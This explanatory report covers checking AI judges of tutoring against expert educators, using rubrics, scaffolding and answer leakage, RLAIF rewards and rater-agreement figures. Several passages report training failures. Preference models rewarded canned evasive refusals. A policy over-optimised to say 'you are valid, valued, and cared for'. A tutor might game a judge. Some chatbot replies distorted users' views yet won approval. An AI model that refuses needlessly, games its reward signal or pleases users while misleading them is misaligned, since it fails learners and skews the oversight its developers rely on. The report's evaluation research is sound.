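# Validating AI judges of teaching quality and autonomy support against expert educators

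## What AI judges of teaching are and why they are checked against educators

An AI judge of teaching is a language model that scores how well another language model teaches. Developers who build tutors and study assistants on general-purpose chatbots want to know whether a given version teaches well, including whether it gives a hint when a hint is enough and whether the pupil or the chatbot does the thinking. An experienced teacher can tell by reading the transcripts, but they are long, and an AI judge costs less than a teacher's time. Developers can also train the tutor on the judge's scores, which shifts it towards whatever the judge scores highly. Both uses depend on the scores being right. The usual test is to have educators and the judge rate the same replies and see how far they agree.

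Suppose a pupil adding 1/2 and 1/3 writes 2/5, notices that this is less than 1/2, and tells the tutor she is stuck. The tutor might give the answer: "It's 5/6. Turn both fractions into sixths, then add 3/6 and 2/6." It might give a hint: "Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes. Can you find a smaller piece that fits exactly into both?" Or it might refuse: "I can't tell you the answer, but I know you can get there. Have another go!" The refusal sounds like good teaching but gives her no help with the problem.

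The hint is an example of scaffolding, temporary support that makes a task manageable while the learner still does the thinking. A tutor can also scaffold by splitting a problem into parts or setting an easier version first. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor who fits the support to what the learner can currently do and withdraws it as the learner improves.

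Giving the answer is an example of answer leakage, in which the tutor states an answer or key step that the learner should have worked out. Here the tutor states both the answer, "5/6", and the one step the pupil was missing, "turn both fractions into sixths".

Over-scaffolding means doing more of the thinking for a learner than the learner needs. It can happen even if the tutor never reveals the final answer. For example, a tutor helping a pupil add 1/2 and 1/3 might ask her for 2 times 3, then 6 divided by 2, then 6 divided by 3, and then tell her to add the last two results and write the sum over the first. She can answer every question correctly and arrive at 5/6 without learning anything about fractions. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked experienced maths teachers to annotate transcripts of real tutoring sessions, and one teacher described a similar case.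 The student had said he or she could do the problem alone, but the tutor still used guiding questions to lead the student through every step. The teacher called this over-scaffolding and added that the tutor had lost the chance to find out what the student understood.

Researchers use these words differently. In their list of tutoring moves, Zhang and colleagues count giving the answer outright as one kind of scaffolding, which may or may not be too much help. Neagu and colleagues compared four benchmarks of AI tutors and found that all four treat withholding the answer as a mark of scaffolding. Agreement between a judge and teachers on "scaffolding" can therefore mean different things in different studies.

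Autonomy support also applies outside lessons. It means helping people reason and choose for themselves, and it includes respecting what they have asked for. If the person adding 1/2 and 1/3 is a carpenter in the middle of a job, the hint is a nuisance and the plain answer is right. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Simply providing the code someone asks for could serve a person who has no wish to learn to write it, but let down a person who has said they want to get better at coding.

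### The assistance dilemma

Since 2007, learning scientists have called the question of how much to help a learner the "assistance dilemma". Help makes a learner more likely to finish a task, but it also leaves her less to do, and she learns largely by doing. Withholding help leaves the work to her, but if she has no idea how to start, she gets frustrated and does none of it. The right amount of help depends on the learner, the task and the moment.

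Too much help from a tutor can hinder learning. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

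*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) reports a similar but less dramatic pattern in students' programming conversations with a chatbot. When a student's message showed high confusion, the student came back with the same issue 10.3% of the time if the chatbot gave a direct answer, compared with 5.3% when it didn't give one. When the message showed high cognitive load, confusion fell after 28.6% of scaffolded hints and 19.8% of other replies. These are correlations, and students who got direct answers may have had harder problems.

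On the other side of the dilemma, Neagu and colleagues warn that a student kept waiting may get frustrated and bypass the tutor. Chat makes this easy because people don't mind being rude to a chatbot. In one conversation they followed turn by turn, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. Older research on help-seeking distinguishes asking for just enough help to continue from asking someone else to do the task, and associates the latter with shallow learning. Neagu and colleagues add that students who skip the scaffolding are not always avoiding work, because some have a different goal from the one the chatbot assumes.

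Whether a tutor withheld the answer is a poor measure of how well it taught. A judge that checked only for this would pass the hint, the refusal and the string of arithmetic questions, though only the hint helps the pupil. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of existing benchmarks, arguing that most either always penalise too much help or always reward scaffolding, whatever the situation. By majority vote, their teachers marked 738 moments as right for scaffolding and 260 as right for demanding more of the student instead, for example by asking them to explain a correct answer or try a harder problem. Even a well-made hint could therefore be the wrong move at about one in four of the marked moments.

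### How a judge's verdicts become a reward

A developer gives an AI judge the conversation so far, the tutor's reply and usually a pedagogy rubric, which lists criteria for good teaching and explains how to score each one. The judge returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, or chooses between two replies if it is given a pair. That choice is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two tutors is better.

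In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In the older form of the method, people compare responses and their preferences determine the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge to make the comparisons instead.

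In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used RLAIF to train an Anthropic chatbot to be harmless, and their procedure shows where a teaching principle would fit. The chatbot first wrote two responses to the same prompt. A separate feedback model then received the conversation, a principle in plain English and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B), and completed the sentence "The answer is:". Under one principle, the feedback model had to pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers drew one of sixteen principles at random for each comparison.

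They did not simply record the letter. They took the probability that the feedback model assigned to each option and rescaled the two to add up to one:

P(A preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the feedback model puts 0.6 on (A) and 0.2 on (B), the label is 0.75 in favour of (A). Near-ties get labels close to 0.5, and Bai and colleagues got much better results this way than with all-or-nothing labels. They then trained another model, the preference model, on these labels to give any response a single score, which was used as the policy's reward.

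AI judges are attractive because they can label comparisons at a large scale. The training set held 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons. Teachers would need about 6,000 hours to label that many, even at an optimistic two minutes each. At the $35 an hour that Zhang and colleagues initially paid their teachers, this would cost more than $200,000.

To train for teaching, the question "Which response better helps the user reason for themselves?" can replace the harmlessness principle. The feedback model compares the answer 5/6 with the hint about smaller pieces. If it applies the principle as a teacher would, it assigns most of its probability to the hint. After training on thousands of such comparisons, the preference model scores hints above answers, and the policy starts to give hints.

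A feedback model that treats the principle as "do not state the answer" has no basis for rating a hint above a refusal. It might even rate the refusal higher, because the refusal leaves all of the reasoning to the pupil. A policy trained on enough of these ratings learns to refuse.

Something very similar has happened with human raters. In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses, and "I can't answer that" is harmless. The workers followed these instructions, which left out that the researchers also wanted responses to engage with the question. Bai and colleagues think the workers' choices taught their earlier preference model to reward evasion, and the chatbots they trained against it often gave canned refusals on sensitive subjects. For the new evaluations, they told workers to prefer a response that engaged with the question over an evasive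 one when both were equally harmless.

Anthropic already uses principles of the "reason for themselves" kind. *Claude's Constitution* lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among the things the company wants from its models. When Anthropic published the document, it explained that Claude models use it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Raters who prefer the answer

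A teaching principle is rarely the only influence on the reward. Bai and colleagues replaced human labels only for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they kept 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained one preference model on both sets. This worked partly because the sets covered different prompts, with ordinary requests in one and attempts to provoke harmful replies in the other. A pupil's question about fractions is both an ordinary request and a case where the teaching principle applies. If the people labelling for helpfulness prefer "5/6" and the AI judge prefers a hint, their labels conflict, and the outcome depends on how much of each is in the training data. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) describe the same conflict in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a Google report on an early AI tutor, where they note that chatbot training aims at a kind of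 helpfulness that is often at odds with learning.

Whether people prefer direct answers seems to depend on when they are asked. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) reports that 62% of educators favoured indirect scaffolding, while 68% of students favoured direct help. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), each of 132 students rated one of four AI teaching assistants for programming, which either answered directly or responded in a Socratic style, with or without full context. The Socratic assistant with full context scored 3.53 on average for help in completing the task, and the other three scored between 4.12 and 4.27. The Socratic style alone cannot explain the lower score, because the Socratic assistant without context did about as well as the direct ones. Perhaps students find questions more irritating when the tutor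 clearly could just give the answer.

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), by contrast, surveyed 330 students and found that 65.6% wanted hints so that they could continue thinking, while 3.0% wanted the correct answer. The samples differ, but students describing an ideal tutor in a survey also have no unfinished exercise in front of them, whereas students rating a reply straight after receiving it do. Those immediate ratings are the ones that chatbot developers can collect in bulk.

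The same pattern appears outside homework. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but not when their beliefs had. A preference model trained on these ratings would learn from that initial approval.

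### Why educators, and what remains to ask

Expert educators serve as the reference for AI judges because they can label a single reply. If learners' approval is an unreliable guide, another option is to measure learning. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which students with access to poorly designed AI help did better in practice and worse later without it. But such a test takes weeks, requires pupils, and evaluates a whole tutor rather than individual replies.

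Expert educators are an imperfect reference because they sometimes disagree. The 27 teachers in Zhang and colleagues' study had all taught maths for more than three years, and 14 had taught it for more than ten. When several of them commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, they were unanimous 68% of the time. An AI judge cannot agree with every teacher when they disagree with each other, so some of its apparent errors will be defensible opinions.

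Another reason to check a judge before trusting it is that it is usually the same sort of model as the tutor. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models with a minimal prompt often over-scaffold and seldom push a student who is ready for more. When similar models labelled transcripts, they recognised scaffolding far more reliably than such pushes. The researchers suspect that the two weaknesses are linked, in which case the judge will be most lenient about the faults the tutor is most likely to have.

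Anyone who wants to rely on an AI judge of teaching therefore needs to check whether its verdicts match those of expert educators, on hard cases as well as on average, and whether the match is good enough to train on. Training requires a closer match because a policy in training drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. For example, when Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot too long, it began to tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. A tutor might similarly learn to end every reply with a question, whether or not the pupil needed one. A judge that agrees with teachers nine times in ten on today's tutors could do much worse on replies from a tutor trained to score well with it.

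## Writing the rubric the judge will apply

A judge applies the standard in its prompt, so whoever writes the prompt has to decide what good teaching is. The easiest option is to skip that decision and have the judge score how helpful each reply is. Developers already score chatbots in general this way, and a good hint is helpful.

Guidance and direct answers are both helpful, so a helpfulness score may not distinguish a tutor that guides students from one that gives them answers. Before relying on the score, a developer can check this by collecting replies from one tutor of each kind and having the judge score every reply twice, once for helpfulness and once against a pedagogy rubric.

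A statistic called Cliff's delta measures how well each set of scores tells the two tutors apart. Pair every score in group A with every score in group B. Delta is the share of pairs in which A is higher, minus the share in which A is lower:

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap. At a delta of 0.10 with no ties, one tutor would score higher in 55% of the pairs and the other in 45%, so the score would barely separate them.

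On two of the three base models, the two judges also rated different kinds of tutor as more helpful. A developer who trained a tutor on helpfulness scores could therefore push it towards or away from giving answers just by switching judges.

A rubric with a delta of 1 could still be a poor measure of teaching, because a judge that only checked whether a reply contained the answer might separate the two tutors equally well.

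### Two published rubrics

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) proposes eight criteria for a tutor's reply to a pupil who has just made a mistake in maths or become confused. It also introduces MRBench, a set of 192 tutoring conversations with 1,596 possible next replies, some by human tutors and some by language models.

| Dimension | What the rater decides | Desired label |
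|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Did the tutor recognise the mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Did the tutor point to where it is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Did the tutor give the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Did the tutor give correct and relevant help, such as a hint or explanation? | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
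| Coherence | Is the reply consistent with what the student said? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes |

On MRBench, revealing the answer always counts against the tutor. Maurya and colleagues justify this by noting that the conversations in their data are short and the mistakes come early, so there is still time for a hint. The rule would be wrong for a carpenter who just needs the sum. It also covers only the final answer, so a tutor who said "turn both fractions into sixths" and stopped there would pass, despite having told the pupil the one step she was missing.

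The other dimensions are meant to catch a tutor who withholds the answer but gives no other help. The human novices in MRBench withheld the answer in 80% of their replies, but raters found good guidance in only 12% and a clear next step in under 2%. Their replies tended to be short and vague, like "this is a good try".

Google's LearnLM team wrote a longer rubric to evaluate its education-tuned model. The version in *LearnLM* (2024) has 29 statements about the tutor, covering cognitive load, active learning, metacognition (the student's awareness of their own thinking), curiosity, adaptivity and overall quality. Experts with tutoring experience read a whole conversation and rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale.

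Three of the statements concern answers, and the first can conflict with the other two. The tutor should not give answers away too quickly, withhold information unproductively, or refuse any reasonable question. The refusal in the fractions example does well on the first statement and badly on the other two, which is probably how a teacher would want it scored.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this guidance underspecified, since the rubric doesn't define "too quickly" for a particular pupil. An experienced tutor can judge this from practice, but an AI judge may share the assessed tutor's tendency to help too much.

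The LearnLM team left ideal tutoring undefined partly because, after talking to schools and education companies, it concluded that ideal tutoring varies too much between ages, subjects and cultures for a single definition. The team prefers to let the teacher or developer write instructions for each tutor, and it asks experts, among other questions, which of two tutors followed its instructions better. Whoever writes the instructions still has to decide what good tutoring is, but a judge can check "do not reveal the answer" more easily than "teach well".

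### One score or several

GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its MRBench replies, but raters judged that 76% of its replies gave good guidance, because the answers often came with useful explanations. A single score would hide this difference, so Maurya and colleagues told their raters to treat each dimension as independent, even though a reply that gives the answer usually leaves the student with less to do.

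Training requires a single score, so each criterion needs a weight. Maurya and colleagues left the weighting for future work. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for high-school science and maths, sets explicit weights. The judge passes or fails a reply on each criterion. Critical criteria are worth 5 points, minor ones are worth 1, and some serious faults subtract 5.

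In one of their examples, a student is stuck on a standard deviation. A reply loses 5 points for revealing the final answer, earns 5 for explaining why the student should take the square root of the variance, and earns 1 for clear formatting. On these three criteria, a clearly formatted reply that explains the square root but gives away the answer scores 5 + 1 − 5 = 1, the same as a clearly formatted reply that does neither. Few teachers would call those replies equally good, but training on this total would reward a policy equally for both.

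Alternatively, raters can weigh the different qualities themselves and make one overall choice. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), also by the LearnLM team, 206 experts compared pairs of conversations and judged which model better supported the learner's goals. An overall choice can reflect things that nobody thought to put in the rubric. The drawback for validation is that it doesn't show why a judge and an expert disagreed, whereas ratings on separate criteria show where they differed.

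### Labels and scales

A yes/no label is the simplest to apply, but it gives a barely adequate hint the same label as an excellent one. Most MRBench dimensions have a middle label, "to some extent". For guidance, it means that the help was incomplete or partly or wholly wrong. For mistake identification, raters are instructed to use it when the case is ambiguous or uncertain. Because this second use may reflect the rater's uncertainty rather than the tutor's performance, a judge trained to match these labels would learn a mixture of the two.

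Finer scales help only if the replies spread out along them. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) built a five-level scale of how directly a reply helps the student and applied it to 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies landed on just two levels, "Explaining" and "Solving". The scale also measures how much help a reply gives, not whether that amount was right, so a developer would have to decide which level is best before using it as a reward. A reply that solves the whole problem gets a high "scaffolding level" on Lee and Park's scale, but would count as not scaffolded at all under other rubrics.

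The direction of the scale matters too. In the prompt that Maurya and colleagues gave their AI judges, 1 meant "yes" and 3 meant "no", so the best score was 1 on seven dimensions and 3 on revealing the answer. A model used to scales where higher is better could easily reverse the scores. Most of the judges' scores did correlate negatively with the human labels, though Maurya and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited grasp of teaching.

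Some criteria also need a "not applicable" option. A rater cannot decide whether a tutor responded well to frustration if the student never became frustrated. The LearnLM rubric has this option for every statement, and raters who use it must explain why. Without the option, raters would have to make up a score, and the judge would then be compared against that score.

### One turn or a whole conversation

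MRBench raters see the conversation so far and grade only the next reply. This suits training well, because the reward goes to the reply that earned it, but it is a poor way to detect over-scaffolding. "What is 2 times 3?" looks harmless by itself. A rater would have to read on through "6 divided by 2" and "6 divided by 3" to see that the tutor has done all the thinking.

LearnLM's raters could see this because they read conversations of at least ten turns. But a low mark for a whole conversation does not show which reply caused it. Zhang and colleagues chose a length in between, giving their tutors three turns with a simulated student, because a strategy such as breaking a problem into steps often needs more than one turn to show.

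Another compromise is to label every turn and report the average. A tutor that leaks the answer in one turn out of ten has a leakage rate of only 10%, but after that turn the pupil may have nothing left to work out. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the turns, so it is the same whether the tutor hints before telling or tells before hinting. This problem becomes more serious when a developer uses the average for training.

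### Whether the tutor hinted, and whether it should have

Most of these criteria describe behaviour, such as hinting or revealing. It is harder to judge whether a hint was right for this pupil at this moment, and Zhang and colleagues don't leave that to the AI. The teachers decide by majority vote whether each moment calls for scaffolding or a harder push. A language model then classifies only what the tutor did, and the tutor gets credit if that matches the teachers' decision, according to Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), where some of the researchers work.

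This division gives the AI the easier half of the job, but it works only for moments that teachers have already annotated. A policy in training constantly produces new conversations, and no teacher has decided what each one requires. For these conversations, either the judge makes that decision or the developer writes a rule.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes how such a rule can go wrong. In the paper's programming tutor, an AI judge checks each draft reply against a ceiling on how much help the student may get. Confident students had a low ceiling so that they would struggle productively. The judge applied this ceiling correctly, but it looked too strict because it kept sending back replies that seemed reasonable. Rewording the judge's prompt would not have fixed the problem, because the ceiling itself was too low for a confident student with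 a bug in their code, who needs a more specific hint than a confident student who is just starting.

The same project found a gap in a rule against showing code. The tutor wrote no code, but it told the student that they had used "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". The developers replaced the rule with a fuller one that required the tutor to point to the area, ask one leading question, and never name the bug or the fix.

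### General or item-specific criteria

All of these rubrics apply the same criteria to every conversation, but TutorBench has separate criteria for each of its 1,490 prompts. A subject expert writes a model reply, then lists what a good reply must contain or avoid. For the standard deviation problem, the criterion specifies the number 2.74, so the judge does not have to work out what would count as giving the answer away.

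How much a list of known issues for each task helps the judge seems to depend on the criterion. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) describes an AI grader that scores students' reasoning with AI. When the researchers removed the grader's list, the gap between its scores for strong and weak learners fell from 2.00 points to 0.45 for the skill "judging", but rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for "framing". The grader could assess framing from the general rubric, but it needed the list to assess judging. This grader scored learners, not tutors, but the criterion "did the tutor reveal the key step?" looks more like "judging", since the AI judge has to know what the key step is.

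An expert has to write item-specific criteria for every problem, and those criteria cannot cover a question that a pupil makes up on the spot. A developer could keep a general rubric and attach a short note to each practice problem that names the steps the pupil should find for herself.

### One criterion applied to the fractions exchange

The exact wording of a criterion can matter as much as these larger choices. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, wanted to know whether AI tutors teach some groups of students worse than others, and for that they needed labels for individual tutor turns. They adapted the MRBench dimensions, and three researchers in AI for education refined the wording over four workshops. To decide whether a turn is "scaffolded", an annotator works through four questions:

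1. Does the turn contain a question or task for the student? If not, the label is 0.
2. Is it specific, aimed at a particular computation, concept or step? If not, 0.
3. Does the tutor answer it in the same turn? If so, 0.
4. Does the step meaningfully advance the student towards the solution? If so, 1; otherwise 0.

Here is the procedure applied to the pupil stuck on 1/2 + 1/3. The last row is the over-scaffolding tutor's first turn.

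| Tutor's turn | Task? | Specific? | Self-answered? | Advances? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's 5/6. Turn both fractions into sixths, then add 3/6 and 2/6." | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 0 |
| "I can't tell you the answer, but I know you can get there. Have another go!" | Yes | No | – | – | 0 |
| "Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes. Can you find a smaller piece that fits exactly into both?" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
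| "What is 2 times 3?" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

The first three labels are what a teacher would hope for. The answer sets a task, but fails because the tutor has already completed that task. The refusal fails because "have another go" doesn't direct the student to a particular step.

The problem is with the fourth label. The rubric excludes trivial steps that lead nowhere, but 2 times 3 passes because it gives the denominator the pupil needs. The later questions in that string pass in the same way, so a tutor who does all of the pupil's thinking can earn a perfect scaffolding rate. The rubric itself gives a very similar example of scaffolding, in which the tutor has the student work out 50/60 and then multiply the result by 12.

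The separate criterion for answer leakage may catch what this one misses, because it covers key steps as well as final answers. "What is 2 times 3?" gives away a key step, that the pupil should multiply the denominators. Zhao and colleagues state that a turn can count as both scaffolded and leaking. A developer who rewarded only the scaffolding label would lose the check for leakage.

The prompt for their AI judge leaves out the fourth question and instead requires that the task take "real thinking". With that wording, the judge might reject "What is 2 times 3?" but accept "What is half of ten?", which gets the pupil no nearer to 5/6.

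The two texts differ more on leakage. Annotators could mark a directional hint as "no leak". The judge's prompt allows that label only if the tutor repeats what the student has said, asks a question with no subject content, or gives purely procedural advice such as "try again". When in doubt, the judge must choose "leak". Read literally, the prompt would label the hint about smaller pieces a leak, because it mentions halves and thirds, and would label the refusal "no leak". The judge did not always apply the prompt this literally. In a published example, it found no leak in a question about what happens to the boundary between a liquid and a gas as temperature and pressure rise, even though that question clearly has subject content.

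In the same conversation, the judge was too lenient about scaffolding. The tutor asked why a "supercritical" fluid has that name, then gave the answer in the next sentence. The judge's prompt excludes questions that the tutor answers, but the judge still gave credit for this one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prompt has a tie-breaking rule for leakage but none for scaffolding. Adding one would be an easy fix to try. It would also help to give the annotators and the judge the same text, because otherwise a disagreement between them may come from the wording rather than the judge.

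## Collecting educators' ratings to compare the judge with

Once the rubric is ready, a developer can check the judge's scores against educators' ratings. The result depends on the educators and the sample as well as on the judge. Raters who can see the judge's scores will tend to agree with them, and if all the replies in the sample are similarly good, the raters and the judge will have little to disagree about.

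### Who the experts are

Papers on AI tutors often report that human raters checked an automatic score, but the raters' backgrounds vary widely. The table below compares five studies, two of which are new to this report. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested a programming tutor designed not to give answers. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) trained a model to raise an automatic score for how well its lesson plans suited the learner, and had educators rate the plans before and after training.

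| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27 maths teachers, all with more than three years' experience | Moments in real tutoring sessions | 3.5 on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three researchers in AI for education | 180 tutor turns | 3 |
| Lee and Park | Two of the paper's own authors | 300 chatbot replies | 2 |
| Gai and colleagues | Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course | 200 tutor replies | 3 |
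| Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz | 31 people with education degrees, enrolled in a graduate programme on AI and education | 38 lesson plans, in two rounds | 6.5 on average |

Only Zhang and colleagues report that every rater had years of teaching experience. They recruited through their own networks and gave candidates a trial task before hiring them. Raters recruited this way may agree with each other about teaching more than maths teachers in general do.

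The raters in Lee and Park's study were two of its own authors, who worked without seeing each other's labels or the AI's. They gave the same label 95% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people who designed the scale can therefore apply it consistently, but teachers might distinguish "Explaining" from "Solving" differently.

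"Validated against experts" can therefore mean that a judge agrees with working teachers, or that it agrees with the people who wrote its rubric. Even a fuller description can mislead. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, checked GPT-4o's scores for replies to children's maths mistakes against "experienced human tutors", who were four undergraduates and four PhD students. They may well be good tutors, but many readers would not expect that phrase to describe students.

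How much raters' teaching experience matters depends on the criterion. Anyone who knows Java can see whether a reply contains the corrected code, but judging whether the student needed to see it takes experience with students. A developer could have subject specialists rate answer leakage and have teachers, who are more expensive, rate only over-scaffolding.

### The ExplainRoute ratings

Gai and colleagues' study shows how a careful comparison works and where it can still go wrong. Their tutor reads one line of Java and a learner's explanation of what the line does, then replies. The researchers compared five versions, or conditions:

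- **Direct** gives the answer.
- **Open** asks the learner to explain the code again or to explain a small change to it.
- **Socratic** asks one question about what the learner seems to have missed.
- **Adaptive** first diagnoses the learner's understanding, then chooses between an open and a Socratic question.
- **No-State** cannot see the learner's explanation, so it can only ask a general question about the line.

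The researchers took 40 records, each a line of code with one learner's explanation, and collected a reply to each record from every version, for 200 replies in total. The three teaching assistants scored each reply from 1 to 5 on grounding in the code, diagnosis of the learner's understanding, actionability, safety from answer leakage, and adherence to the assigned strategy. An AI judge scored the replies using the same rubric and information. The assistants practised together on other items, then rated independently. The researchers had fixed the items, the rubric and the analysis in advance.

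The assistants' overall scores agreed only fairly well, with a kappa of 0.32. This version of kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was low mainly because most replies scored near the top. Grounding, leakage safety and adherence all averaged 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5. On these criteria, the assistants gave identical scores 78–87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point. This agreement does little to raise kappa, because raters who give nearly everything a 5 will usually match by chance. Kappa was higher on criteria where the replies varied more, at 0.71 for actionability and 0.57 for diagnosis.

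The judge and the assistants broadly agreed on which replies were better. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both put No-State last and Direct second to last, with the other three versions close together at the top.

The assistants and the judge disagreed about how bad the worst replies were. The assistants gave scores 0.27 points higher on average, largely because they gave No-State 3.92 and the judge gave it 2.82. A developer choosing the best version could have relied on either. With a pass mark of 3.5, however, the average No-State reply would pass with the assistants and fail with the judge. The study cannot show who was right. Perhaps the assistants accepted a sensible general question, while the judge marked it down for ignoring what the learner had said.

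The sample was also narrow, because all 200 replies came from a pool covering just 11 lines of code, and many dealt with the same line.

### What the raters should see

In Gai and colleagues' evaluation, which they call blinded, the assistants and the judge both saw the name of the condition because they needed it to score adherence to the strategy. The researchers acknowledge that the name, especially a descriptive one like "No-State", could have influenced the other scores too. If it pushed the assistants' and the judge's scores in the same direction, it would have made them agree more. Raters could avoid this by scoring adherence last and seeing the strategy only then.

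Letting raters see the judge's scores is a more serious problem. To check one of their measures, Neagu and colleagues asked two people to read 282 chats alongside the judge's scores and mark whether they agreed overall. This is quick and catches clearly wrong scores. But a rater who would have given a 2 may accept a 3 that looks reasonable, so the method probably overstates how often the judge and a person would independently choose the same score.

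Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had a harder task because the same educators rated plans twice, several weeks apart. Between rounds, the researchers replaced 30 of the 38 plans, kept the other eight unchanged, shuffled the order and did not tell the educators what had changed. If the educators had become stricter or more tired, their ratings of those eight would have fallen too.

### Choosing replies that differ in quality

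A random sample of a competent tutor's replies will contain few poor ones. In Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's first round, 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which left few differences in quality for the educators to agree on. Lee and Park stratified their sample, but replies that gave little help were still rare in it. Their check therefore mainly tests whether the AI can tell an explanation from a full solution, and it provides little evidence about hints.

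One remedy is to mix replies from different sources. Cho and colleagues gave their tutors two sets of 20 conversations, which included replies by novices, by expert teachers and by GPT-4o with various kinds of guidance. The tutors did not know the source of each reply.

A developer can also write the difficult cases, such as the refusal and the string of arithmetic questions for the pupil adding 1/2 and 1/3. A judge that only looks for "5/6" would pass both.

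Adding poor replies means the sample no longer resembles ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues asked teachers to look for moments where a tutor had scaffolded or pushed the student, or should have, so their data contain many missed opportunities. These moments are a demanding test for the judge, but its error rate on them may differ from its error rate on typical conversations.

The developer should also set aside part of the sample, without looking at it, until the judge's prompt is final. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) tested an AI annotator on 230 messages from chemistry tutoring sessions and revised the prompt until its labels closely matched human ones. The resulting kappa of 0.86 is encouraging, but a prompt revised to fit particular messages may do worse on new ones. Lee and Park reserved half of their 300 replies for a final test.

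### Comparisons in Google's learning arena

Asking raters to choose between two tutors avoids the problem of leniency, since even a generous rater has to prefer one or declare a tie. The LearnLM team did this on a large scale in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. The study compared AI tutors and did not validate a judge, but a developer could use the same design to collect educators' choices and check how often a judge agrees with them.

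In the first stage, 189 educators played learners in 49 scenarios. Each scenario set out a topic, a goal, a persona and an opening message. The educator talked to one model and then another through the same interface, without knowing which models they were. This produced 1,333 pairs of conversations. Educators wrote their messages as they went along instead of sending both models identical ones, so each model's replies could affect the rest of its conversation.

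The team thought that playing a student convincingly might interfere with judging the teaching, so in the second stage it gave the transcripts to a pool of 206 educators and experts. About three of them assessed each pair without knowing which models had produced the conversations, and the order was random. They rated each conversation on a 25-statement version of the LearnLM rubric before choosing the better tutor, so the ratings could help explain each choice.

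The educators who played students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but the reviewers ranked Gemini first. The LearnLM team suggests that what feels helpful to a student is often poor teaching. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was "not good at all" as a tutor.

Gemini's slowness may explain part of the gap. The role-players often complained about it, and one mentioned a ten-minute wait. The reviewers read finished transcripts, so they had no reason to mark Gemini down for being slow. An AI judge also reads transcripts, so the reviewers are the fairer comparison for it, even if real students would mind the wait.

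Comparisons don't show whether either tutor was any good. A rater who prefers the refusal to the plain answer may still think both failed the pupil. Developers who need tutors to meet a minimum standard still have to collect scores.

### How many raters, and the human ceiling

With only one educator's rating per reply, a developer cannot tell whether a disagreement reflects the judge's error or the rater's quirks. A second educator's rating shows how much educators differ, and averaging more ratings gives a steadier reference.

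Cho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many raters are enough. Six tutors rated each reply, and the reliability of their average was 0.81 for one set and 0.77 for the other. Reliability here estimates the share of variation in the averaged scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts reliability for a different number of raters, gives about 0.4 for a single tutor and about 0.65 for three. A judge compared with just one of these tutors could look poor mainly because the tutor's scores were noisy.

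If experts are scarce, they don't all need to rate everything. *iRULER* (2026), a study of essay revision, had two English tutors rate the same 24 essays and divide another 72 between them. The shared essays showed how well the tutors agreed, and the others made the sample larger. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz gave each educator eight plans and assigned 10 to 13 educators to each plan. Only 31 of the 51 invited educators completed both rounds, so some plans got as few as four ratings.

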